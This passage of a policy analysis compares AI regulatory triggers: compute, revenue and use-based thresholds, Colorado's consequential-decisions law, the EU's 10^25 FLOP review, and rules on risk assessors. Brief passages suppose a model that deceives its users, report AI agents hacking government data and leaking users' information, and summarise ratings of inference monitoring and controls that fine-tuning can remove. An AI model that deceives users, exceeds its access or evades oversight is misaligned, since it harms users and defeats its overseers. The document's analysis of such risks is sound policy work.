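Four invented companies show how the rules differ. In this example, "basic" duties mean publishing a transparency report when releasing a model. "Full" duties add a published safety framework, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and a yearly independent audit, roughly as in Illinois. The thresholds are 10^26 operations and $500 million.

| Developer | Largest model | Revenue | Compute only | Revenue only | Combined |
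|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, an established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | Full | Full | Full |
| Birch, a laboratory funded by investors | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Full | None | Basic |
| Cedar, a large software group | 4 × 10^25 | $20 billion | None | Full | None |
| Damson, a biology start-up | 10^24 | $5 million | None | None | None |
| Dangerous cases missed | | | Cedar, Damson | Birch, Damson | Cedar, Damson and most of Birch |

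Suppose Cedar has used distillation to build a model as good at hacking as Alder's. A compute-only rule with a threshold of 10^26 would miss it, although the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would cover it.

Suppose that Birch has one of the most capable models in the world and poor security. A revenue-only rule requires nothing of Birch. The combined rule requires only a transparency report, and not even that if Birch keeps the model for its own use. Such internal use is one of the situations that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan most.

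None of the three rules covers Damson, even if its model could help someone design a dangerous virus. Lowering the revenue threshold enough to include Damson would also bring in thousands of harmless small companies.

The combined rule gives full duties only to Alder, so it is narrower than either simple rule. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can afford, which weakens the argument that the combined rule protects small companies from heavy compliance costs. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, Birch's training run would have cost about $140 million for computing alone, more than twice its annual revenue. A company with investors willing to fund such a run can also afford an audit.

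A law could impose full duties on a company that meets either test. That would cover Alder, Birch and Cedar, but the law would have to define "AI developer" narrowly enough to exclude supermarket chains that train small models to predict sales.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover Birch if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, which it might not, since its largest training run cost far less. They also suggest a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. Training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, or spending $100 million on its compute, would bring all of the company's risky activities under the law. The hybrid would cover Birch fully, including its internal use of models, but would still miss Cedar if Cedar had trained its model cheaply.

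They concede that a developer-based law could miss too much if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leading ones. They think the largest companies would still need special rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest spending heavily on making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, which would help no matter who built the model.

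### The same model in different jobs

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the need for an independent check depends on where someone uses a model. An employer might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening may warrant an outside evaluation. The developer, training compute and model's abilities are the same in both cases.

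They want lawmakers to set criteria for which uses need independent evaluation. The criteria include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does without human involvement, whether it uses sensitive data, and whether people can contest its decisions. In some cases the developer's own tests or an industry's existing rules would be enough.

An evaluation would then apply only to the use that the evaluators examined. A hospital could not rely on an evaluation that an employer had commissioned, and a new version of the model would need a new evaluation. Evaluating each use is more informative than giving a general verdict on a model, but it requires many more evaluations. If 2,000 employers screened applicants with one model and each needed its own evaluation at a hypothetical price of $25,000, the total cost would be $50 million, a hundred times the $500,000 assumed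 earlier for one full evaluation of a model.

Kalkar and colleagues think that current proposals for independent evaluation focus too much on leading developers and catastrophes. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know what happens when they use a product with their own staff and customers, and they can't learn that from tests of the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues work for groups such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, so they may have a professional interest in a larger market for evaluation, but the gap they describe is real. None of the duties on Alder in the table would help a job applicant wrongly rejected by a model.

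There is also a practical argument for regulating uses. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate domestic applications of AI, and already do, but that compliance is hard to verify for the development of more capable systems around the world. A lender or employer has a local address, customers who complain and existing regulators. But Koonin's doubts are mostly about development worldwide, and California can still demand documents from a laboratory in San Francisco even if it can't inspect one abroad.

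### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado has the clearest American example of a use-based trigger, in a law that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026. It replaces a broad AI law that the state passed in 2024 but repealed before it took effect.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence a "consequential decision" about a person, which means that the system's output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor in it. Such decisions concern access to education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential government services, or the terms on which people get them. The bill applies regardless of training compute or the developer's revenue, so it can cover a small program that ranks loan applicants but not the world's largest language model when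 it helps someone write a letter.

The law makes almost the same distinction as Kalkar and colleagues' example. It excludes tools that people use solely to draft, translate or summarise information for human review. It covers employers that use software to score résumés, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that having a person check each score does not exempt them.

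Before using such a system, a company must tell the people affected. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and to have the decision reconsidered by a trained human with the power to change it, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about intended uses and known limitations.

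But Colorado does not require anyone to evaluate the system independently. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the new law dropped the 2024 version's yearly impact assessments and its duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The human reviewer examines one person's case at a time. If a system rejected qualified older applicants slightly more often than younger ones, a reviewer who saw ten cases would be unlikely to notice, but an evaluator with thousands of results could.

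Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that use-based laws can burden far more people than a rule for a few AI companies. Their example was a Texas bill, HB 1709, which defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media or to draft the job description with a language model. Colorado's legislators avoided most of that problem by excluding advertising and drafting tools.

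The number of companies covered is still large. According to Mondaq's *The Statute Was The Threat. The Rule Is The Invoice* (2026), the law has no exemption for small businesses, so a community lender has the same duties as a national bank. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. It also complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance.

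Leaving out government agencies is harder to justify. The act covers essential government services, but the state's Department of Law says that it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If so, a public agency could use software to help decide who receives benefits without owing applicants any of these explanations.

Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the court's order also covers the law that replaced it. Jones Walker reports that xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts the final rules to ask the court to block the law, and that he may not act on violations up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. As of 26 October, he had not adopted the rules. If he adopts them on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, and xAI takes its full 28 days, the state could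 not enforce the law against any violation before 12 February, even if the court ruled immediately.

### Harms that come before ordinary use

A rule about loans or hiring takes effect when a company uses a model, but some of the worst harms could happen earlier. A thief who steals a model's parameters from a developer has no reason to follow rules about how to use it. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 counts risks from developing and storing a model as well as from using and deploying it.

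The first users of a newly released model could also do great harm. Someone who asks it for help with a biological weapon is already planning a serious crime, so another law against that use would add little. The developer can do more to prevent the harm by testing the model and adding safeguards before release.

Other problems begin in training. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users probably won't be able to tell, and they may be the ones it deceives. Regulators would also have to predict which uses are dangerous, even though general-purpose models keep acquiring new uses.

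Kalkar and colleagues list recent breaches in which AI agents themselves hacked into government data, swarmed into external repositories and leaked users' information. If a similar breach happened while a developer was testing its own agents, a law about customers' uses would not apply, because no customer would be using them. A law covering the developer's activities as a company could set conditions for the test.

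This is a strong reason not to rely on use-based rules for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't justify dropping them for lending and hiring. In those cases the harm depends on local data and on how staff use the output, and the developer may not know about either.

### What kind of assessor each trigger needs

A compute or capability threshold requires assessors who can test models, such as specialists in hacking or biology with enough computing power to run long trials. Under a developer-based trigger, assessors would examine an organisation, so they would need to know about computer security, staff vetting and corporate governance. They would also have to return regularly, because a company can change its practices without releasing a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention independent safety auditors for especially risky decisions and, as a stricter option, government inspectors like those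 at nuclear power plants.

Another possibility is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. A proposal in Lawfare would bind every frontier AI developer to such a body's rules, with appeals to the supervising agency and then to federal court. Such an organisation would give the assessors continuing contact with the companies, but critics fear that the industry would capture it.

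If a model's use triggers the assessment, the assessors need to understand the setting in which it is used. A team evaluating a hiring system might need a statistician, someone who knows employment law, and people who understand how recruiters use the scores. Kalkar and colleagues add that some evaluations need members of the affected group, such as people with disabilities to judge whether a product is accessible.

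Such a team doesn't need a large computing budget, but it needs information from two companies. The employer has the records of its decisions, and the developer knows how it trained and tested the model. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency did not provide all of it on time. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the law should require developers to share such information with whoever evaluates the finished system.

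## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

A compute threshold works as a first filter only if the models trained with the most computation include the most capable ones. When Transformer defended thresholds in October 2024, it could point to a consistent record of this. Since then, developers have kept finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation, which lets capable models fall below a fixed threshold. More developers can also afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so ordinary models increasingly exceed it.

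### What scaling laws predict

To derive a scaling law, researchers train a series of models, from small to large, with the same method and the same kind of data, and fit a curve to the results. With the exponent of −0.15 that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a model trained with ten times as much compute should have a loss about 29% lower:

10^(−0.15) ≈ 0.71

Because the method stays the same throughout the series, a developer can use the law to predict what it would gain by applying its own method on a larger scale. The law is poor at predicting how that developer's model will compare with a competitor's, or with one built two years later, because those models differ in design, data and training method.

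One way to compare models trained with different methods is by "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the method's efficiency. Suppose one developer uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations with a standard method, and another uses 5 × 10^25 with a method three times as efficient. The second developer's effective compute is 1.5 × 10^26, and the scaling law predicts that its model will have a loss about 4.5% lower than the first's. But only the first developer's model would count as a frontier model in California.

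Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI has not published either total. If the estimate is right, the most capable model is no longer always the one with the most training compute, even among models from the same developer.

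The reversal weakens compute as a way to rank models more than as a way to filter them. A regulator who examined every model above a threshold would have examined both models, provided that GPT-5 was also above it. A filter's usefulness depends on how far below the leaders' compute totals a capable model can be, and how soon.

### How fast an ability gets cheaper

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls to a tenth after t years, where

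t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

Researchers disagree widely about g. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it was about 3. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about 6, with wide uncertainty. That same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated it at 16 to 60 for developers catching up with an ability another model already has.

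The table applies each estimate to an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3x | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 6x | 1.3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| MIRI researcher, low | 16x | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
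| MIRI researcher, high | 60x | 7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

On any of these estimates, a developer could soon build a model with this ability using less training compute than the American threshold. It is much less certain how long the EU's threshold would keep covering such models, because the estimates range from seven months to a little over two years.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how much less compute language models needed to predict text equally well. A company that is catching up also knows that the ability is achievable, can read what others have published, and may be able to train on the outputs of stronger models. The compute it needs should therefore fall faster than the leaders' own methods improve. The slower rates are relevant to a law meant to find the first model with a dangerous ability, while the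 catch-up rate matters more for a law meant to cover every model that has it.

The catch-up rate is especially important for open models, whose developers publish the parameters, because anyone can run these models on their own computers without any monitoring by the developer. If an open model matched a model trained with 10^26 operations a year earlier, its developer would have needed about 3.3 × 10^25 operations at the slowest catch-up rate and 1.7 × 10^24 at the fastest. The first figure is about three times the EU's threshold, and the second is about a sixth of it.

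The highest estimate, 60x a year, is hard to believe over longer periods. After two years, 2.8 × 10^22 operations would be enough to match a model that originally took 10^26. That is below the 10^23 operations that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, and would cost about $20,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used. Catching up may well be that fast for some abilities over some months, but a legislator should not plan on it continuing for years. Even 3x a year is a serious problem for a fixed threshold, though, because a legislator would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years to keep covering the same ability.

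### Computation spent on answering

Training totals also leave out inference compute, which is the computation spent each time a model answers. Answering requires only the forward pass, so for a model with P parameters that processes T tokens, a rough estimate is:

inference compute ≈ 2 × P × T

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. One attempt at TLO, the simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues want to use as a cyber test, can use 100 million tokens, or about 2 × 10^19 operations for this model. That is 100,000 times as much as the short answer, but only one part in 500,000 of a training run of 10^25 operations.

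Larger token budgets improved results on TLO, so an operator can make a model much more capable for very little compared with the cost of training. The operator might let the model reason longer before answering, have it try many times and keep the best result, or give it tools to check its work. None of these methods changes the model's training compute, so its legal classification stays the same.

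A training threshold can't easily include inference compute, because the total depends on what customers later ask and how much they are willing to spend on each task. A developer could measure the compute used for all of a model's answers in a year, but that total would mostly reflect how popular the model was. For example, enough recipe requests could use more compute than one long cyberattack.

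The European Commission counts the computation a model uses to generate private training text, but not the computation it uses to write the same text for a customer.

Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that the idea that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier". He points to longer reasoning, repeated attempts, software that turns a modest model into a capable agent, and efficient models that run on consumer hardware. He suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when answering.

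That factor of 100 is possible but has not been measured, and it is unlikely to apply to every task. Repeated attempts are most useful when someone can quickly tell which one succeeded. A hacker can see whether a program has got into a network, but someone trying to make a pathogen has to do slow laboratory work to find out whether the instructions were right. Extra inference compute also adds to the gains from training, so a company with a better-trained model can usually stay ahead by using just as much of it. Ansari still regards training compute as useful for choosing which models to examine.

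European law takes some account of what happens after training. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Providers of models above the threshold have to consider how people might use them as agents. But the Commission designates models one at a time, and it first needs evidence that a small model does much better with a large inference budget.

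Ansari also rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling inference. Major providers already use the technology behind 15 of them commercially, but he finds none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven sampled. A regulator could use some of these methods to supervise large commercial services, but probably not a downloaded model on a private computer.

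### How many models are above the lines

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Six of them had appeared in the previous two months, and two were above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these totals will grow until the end of 2028. Kumar did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation where Manning works.

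They began with all the computation that companies would devote to AI. In Epoch's data, the compute used for training had grown 6.3x a year, while a separate forecast, by Romeo Dean, expected compute for all AI work to grow 3.4x a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight because it came from a more detailed analysis:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that 40% of this computation would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to answering users, research experiments and other work. These shares are very uncertain. Dean estimated that training took 40% of the total in 2024, whereas an economic model from Epoch gave 90%.

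They divided the training compute among individual models based on the pattern of earlier years. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one, and about 9% went to models in the next tenfold band down. Each band received roughly ten times as much compute as the band below, but each of its models also used roughly ten times as much, so the bands should contain similar numbers of models.

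The forecast also depends on how much of a year's training compute goes into the largest model. That share was 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022. If the largest model takes half of the total, at most two companies can train at that scale, but if it takes 5%, as many as 20 can. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50% and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first three result columns are running totals, and the last covers only the models released that year.

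| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

On the median forecast, companies would release 32 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2026, but only about 15 of that year's models would be within a factor of ten of the largest in training compute. The threshold would then cover many models trained with less than a tenth of the largest model's compute, even if it missed none of the leaders.

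Kumar and Manning tested their method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and the 90% ranges included every count that Epoch had recorded. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested. Some ranges were also very wide. For 2022, the range for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 4 to 28, and the recorded number was 16.

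Later counts are a better test of the forecasts. If six new models had kept passing 10^25 every two months after April 2025, the total at the end of that year would have been about 55, above the median forecast but within the range. The evidence at 10^26 is less clear. In July 2026 Mondaq reported that a handful of models had passed that threshold. The median forecast was 7 by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026. If "a handful" means five or six, growth above 10^26 has been slower than the median forecast. This could be because other developers were also getting better models from smaller training runs, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, or because some developers had passed 10^26 without anyone outside noticing.

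The forecast is probably too low in one respect, because Epoch's database includes only notable models, such as those with more than a million monthly users or a training cost above a million dollars. Kumar and Manning expect the omission to matter less near the frontier, where most models qualify as notable.

A count of releases also differs from a count of models in the legal sense. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, whatever their names, so five releases with different version numbers might be one model under the Act. The Commission chose this rule because it did not yet see a good way to define how much a model must change to become a new one. Outsiders can't always apply the rule because they may not know which releases share a training run.

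Companies may also keep a model out of the European market, which would reduce the number the EU has to supervise. But a company that modifies another developer's model heavily enough becomes a provider itself, and Kumar and Manning did not count modified models.

The largest uncertainty is in the compute figures. Developers of leading models generally don't publish them, so analysts estimate them from clues such as the number of chips, the length of the training run or the model's likely size. A twofold error matters little on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude, but it can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. If analysts fill the gaps by assuming that a capable model must have used a lot of compute, their estimates can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability.

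### A threshold that follows the largest model

Kumar and Manning also examined "frontier-connected" thresholds, which depend on the largest model at the time. For example, a regulator could look up the most compute used to train any existing model every three months and apply extra duties to any new model trained with more than a tenth of that amount.

With a threshold set relative to the largest training compute total, the number of models covered would stay fairly steady, at a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The median would be 6 to 8 a year with a narrower threshold, at about a third of the largest total, and 20 to 24 with a wider one, at about a thirtieth. A regulator could plan its staffing more easily for 15 new models a year than for a total that grows from 45 to 165, although the 90% range is wide, at 6 to 35. Hooker's proposal to examine a fixed percentage of the year's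 models would not have this advantage, because the number to examine would grow with the number released.

But this kind of threshold rises while the compute needed for any particular ability falls. Suppose the largest total grows 4x a year, the lower end of the growth rate for training compute that Kumar and Manning cite, and methods improve 3x a year. An ability that first appears in the largest model starts at ten times the threshold. The gap shrinks by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 each year, so it closes when

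12^t = 10, or t ≈ 0.93 years

A relative threshold would work well for finding the first model with a dangerous ability but poorly for covering later models with the same ability. After about 11 months, a developer could build such a model with too little compute to reach the threshold. A fixed threshold that started at the same level would cover these models for 2.1 years. At the MIRI researcher's highest rate, 60x, the relative threshold would stop covering them after about five months.

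One company could also move the threshold for everyone. Suppose the largest model used 10^27 operations, which would put the threshold at 10^26. If a competitor then trained a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, regardless of how good that model was. A new model trained with 3 × 10^26 would then escape scrutiny even if it was as dangerous as similar models from the previous quarter. To apply the rule, the regulator would also need an accurate figure for the largest training run, which its developer may most want to keep secret.

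Kumar and Manning think the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the leaders, and they do not say that a relative threshold is better. For the biological and cyber risks that most of these laws address, a model's absolute ability probably matters more, because a working attack is just as harmful after a better model appears. Better defences could reduce the danger over time, but they may not improve as quickly as the threshold rises.

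### The EU's review of 10^25

The European Commission has to decide whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as Harned quotes it in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", but the Commission judges when a change is necessary. According to *Recital 111*, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

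In answers available in March 2025, the European Commission said the aim was to ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". It mentioned changing its value or adding other thresholds.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the 10^25 threshold too blunt and asked for it to be raised to 10^26, arguing that it included less capable models than the Act was originally meant to cover. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

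In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

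The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August with the threshold unchanged. Ansari listed it as 10^25 in September, and by late November there was no sign that the Commission had adopted an amendment. At that time, The Future Society and other groups were urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers say about their models, including how much compute they used. In their open letter, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

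On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, raising the European threshold to 10^26 would reduce the number of models above it at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. But 81 models would be above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so the change would only delay the growth by about two years. It would also match the American states' threshold, and models such as Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

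The case for raising the threshold is strongest if the threshold is meant to select the leading models of the day, as the Commission described it in 2025. If it is meant to cover models that can do a certain amount of harm, better training methods are a reason to lower it. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements as a ground for amending the threshold but does not specify which purpose should determine it.

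A higher threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission could reliably find dangerous models below it and designate them individually. Its decision to give the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority than the threshold therefore seems to have been a mistake. Without good criteria, a scientific panel and the AI Office would have to do more to identify these models, though neither is automatically notified of models below the threshold.

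### Measurements that would settle the dispute

To check whether training compute still identifies the most capable models, a regulator would need reliable compute figures for models on both sides of the threshold. The EU already collects these figures from providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it could publish them in broad bands without naming models. It could also ask providers of models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to report, because otherwise it will know very little about the models the threshold might be missing.

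To make the results comparable, evaluators should also give every model the same tools and number of attempts. They should repeat the tests with small and large token budgets to see how much of the result comes from compute used during inference. They could then calculate, for each year, the percentage of the most capable models that were above the training compute threshold and the percentage of models above the threshold that were among the most capable.

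Suppose evaluators tested 100 models and identified the 20 most capable. If 50 of the 100 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, including all of the top 20, the threshold would have missed none of the top 20, but 60% of the models it selected would have been outside that group. If all of the top 20 were also above 10^26, the Commission could raise the threshold to that level without losing any of them. If five of the top 20 were below 10^25, the threshold would have missed a quarter of them, and the Commission could not justify raising it on the ground that compute still identifies the most capable models.

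To choose between the efficiency estimates, evaluators would need to keep one difficult test unchanged for several years and record the least training compute needed to pass it. If passing first took 10^26 operations and a year later took 3.3 × 10^25, that would support the 3x estimate. If it took only 1.7 × 10^24, the MIRI researcher's highest figure would be right, at least for that ability. These two totals differ by a factor of 20, so evaluators could tell them apart even if each was off by the 30% that the Commission allows.

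## Whom the laws recognise as qualified to assess risk

A regulator can use test results only if it can rely on the people who produced them. Laws and proposals name four kinds of assessor: the company that built the model, a government body, a state-approved private organisation, and a wider group that includes academic researchers and people affected by AI systems. There is a good argument for each, and several laws combine two or three.

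### The developer, under "trust but verify"

A developer's own staff know a model better than anyone else. They can test it during training, compare it with earlier versions and change it when a test goes badly, all without showing a secret product to outsiders.

California's SB 53 trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. In the Carnegie report on the law, Ziosi and her co-authors call this approach "trust but verify", an idea from an earlier California policy report. The approach responds to the concern that legislating early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

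California does not require developers to use outside assessors, so it has so far relied much more on trust in developers than on verification. The Carnegie report acknowledges that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

Penalties for false statements only partly make up for this. The Illinois law, for example, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that ran the usual tests and honestly reported a reassuring result would probably not be penalised, even if a better assessor would have found a danger.

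The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about who should do the testing inside a company. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, such as biological weapons. The Code lists three indications of suitable expertise, any one of which can be enough:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
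- having designed a published evaluation method for that risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience from neighbouring fields if the field is new.

These are tests of expertise, not of independence. Even South Korea's rule, which does demand some independence, lets the assessors work for the company.

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

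The Code also requires providers of models with systemic risk to bring in independent external evaluators in addition to their own teams. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any confidential business information they see.

A provider can skip the external evaluation in two situations. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already been fully assessed. This exemption avoids repeating work on minor variants, but the provider itself makes the comparison.

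The other is that the provider looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

This second exemption is understandable in a young field, since a shortage of evaluators could otherwise keep a model off the market indefinitely. But it makes the duty weakest for risks that few evaluators can assess. If only three teams in the world could properly test for some biological danger, and all three were busy for the four weeks of the call, the model could go on sale with no outside check on that danger. Providers also have little reason to help increase the number of evaluators. The Commission could reduce the problem by keeping its own list of qualified evaluators and asking providers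 to approach everyone on it before claiming the exemption.

The Code is voluntary, so external evaluation is close to a requirement only for companies that have signed it. The AI Act itself does not require it of everyone.

### Experts appointed by a government

A government assessor has no product to sell, can demand information that a company would rather keep private, and may have secret intelligence about who wants to misuse a model. It is also accountable to the public in a way that a private firm is not.

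Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission a backup role in assessing risk. The AI Office may evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

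Either way, the experts have to meet Article 68's criteria for panel members. They need particular expertise in AI, "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. This independence test is broader than those in the American state laws, which mostly concern ties to the company under assessment.

The panel has 60 places, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. Panel members also advise on many other questions, and no single member could assess every risk a model might pose. Article 92 sets no schedule of evaluations, and the Commission will probably use it only for a few models it is already worried about.

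Government bodies also have problems as assessors. Kalkar and colleagues cite political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as reasons to keep even the body that approves assessors at some distance from government. Salary caps are a particular difficulty because AI companies compete for the same staff.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The final text of Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

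Under the statute, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", and part of that competence is a record of taking on technical specialists in frontier-model safety, as staff or as contractors. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by having hired such specialists. This is a weaker requirement than the one in the National Law Review's (2026) summary, which says that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the subject.

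The independence test also has two parts. A developer may not retain an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and it may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the results. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The law also does not expressly bar a person who worked for the developer last month from joining the audit team, but the auditor's report must list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

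No public body approves the auditor beforehand. The developer chooses a firm it believes meets the tests, and the attorney general can object afterwards. Violations such as failing to obtain an audit carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If an audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, a developer would save money by skipping it once, though doing so would also attract bad publicity.

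The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No standards for auditing the safety of frontier models are as settled as those accountants have long had for financial statements, so two competent auditors might examine the same company in quite different ways.

The audit is also limited to compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report safety incidents is in section 15, so an auditor would not have to check whether a company had reported them all. Because the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, there would be little history of compliance to examine in a very early audit.

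Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary of the findings. The developer may redact both the published version and the copy it must send to the state to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, so readers could not always tell whether the missing material mattered.

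### California's approved assessors and registered auditors

Governor Newsom signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a process for recognising expert assessors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register before they do business. MLex (2026) said the bills lay the groundwork for more independent audits and probably preview laws in other states.

SB 813 defines an independent verification organisation as an auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has recognised for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods for doing so. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognition and procedures for withdrawing it. Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for organisations to be recognised, but the statutory deadline applies to the agency's preparatory work.

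The agency must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- employs or engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise";
- manages conflicts of interest, so that financial relationships do not affect its judgement;
- has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed or its affiliates" and is free from that party's control in reaching conclusions.

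An organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not payment that depends on the results. The agency can suspend or end the organisation's recognition for reasons such as conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses or misrepresentations in its reports.

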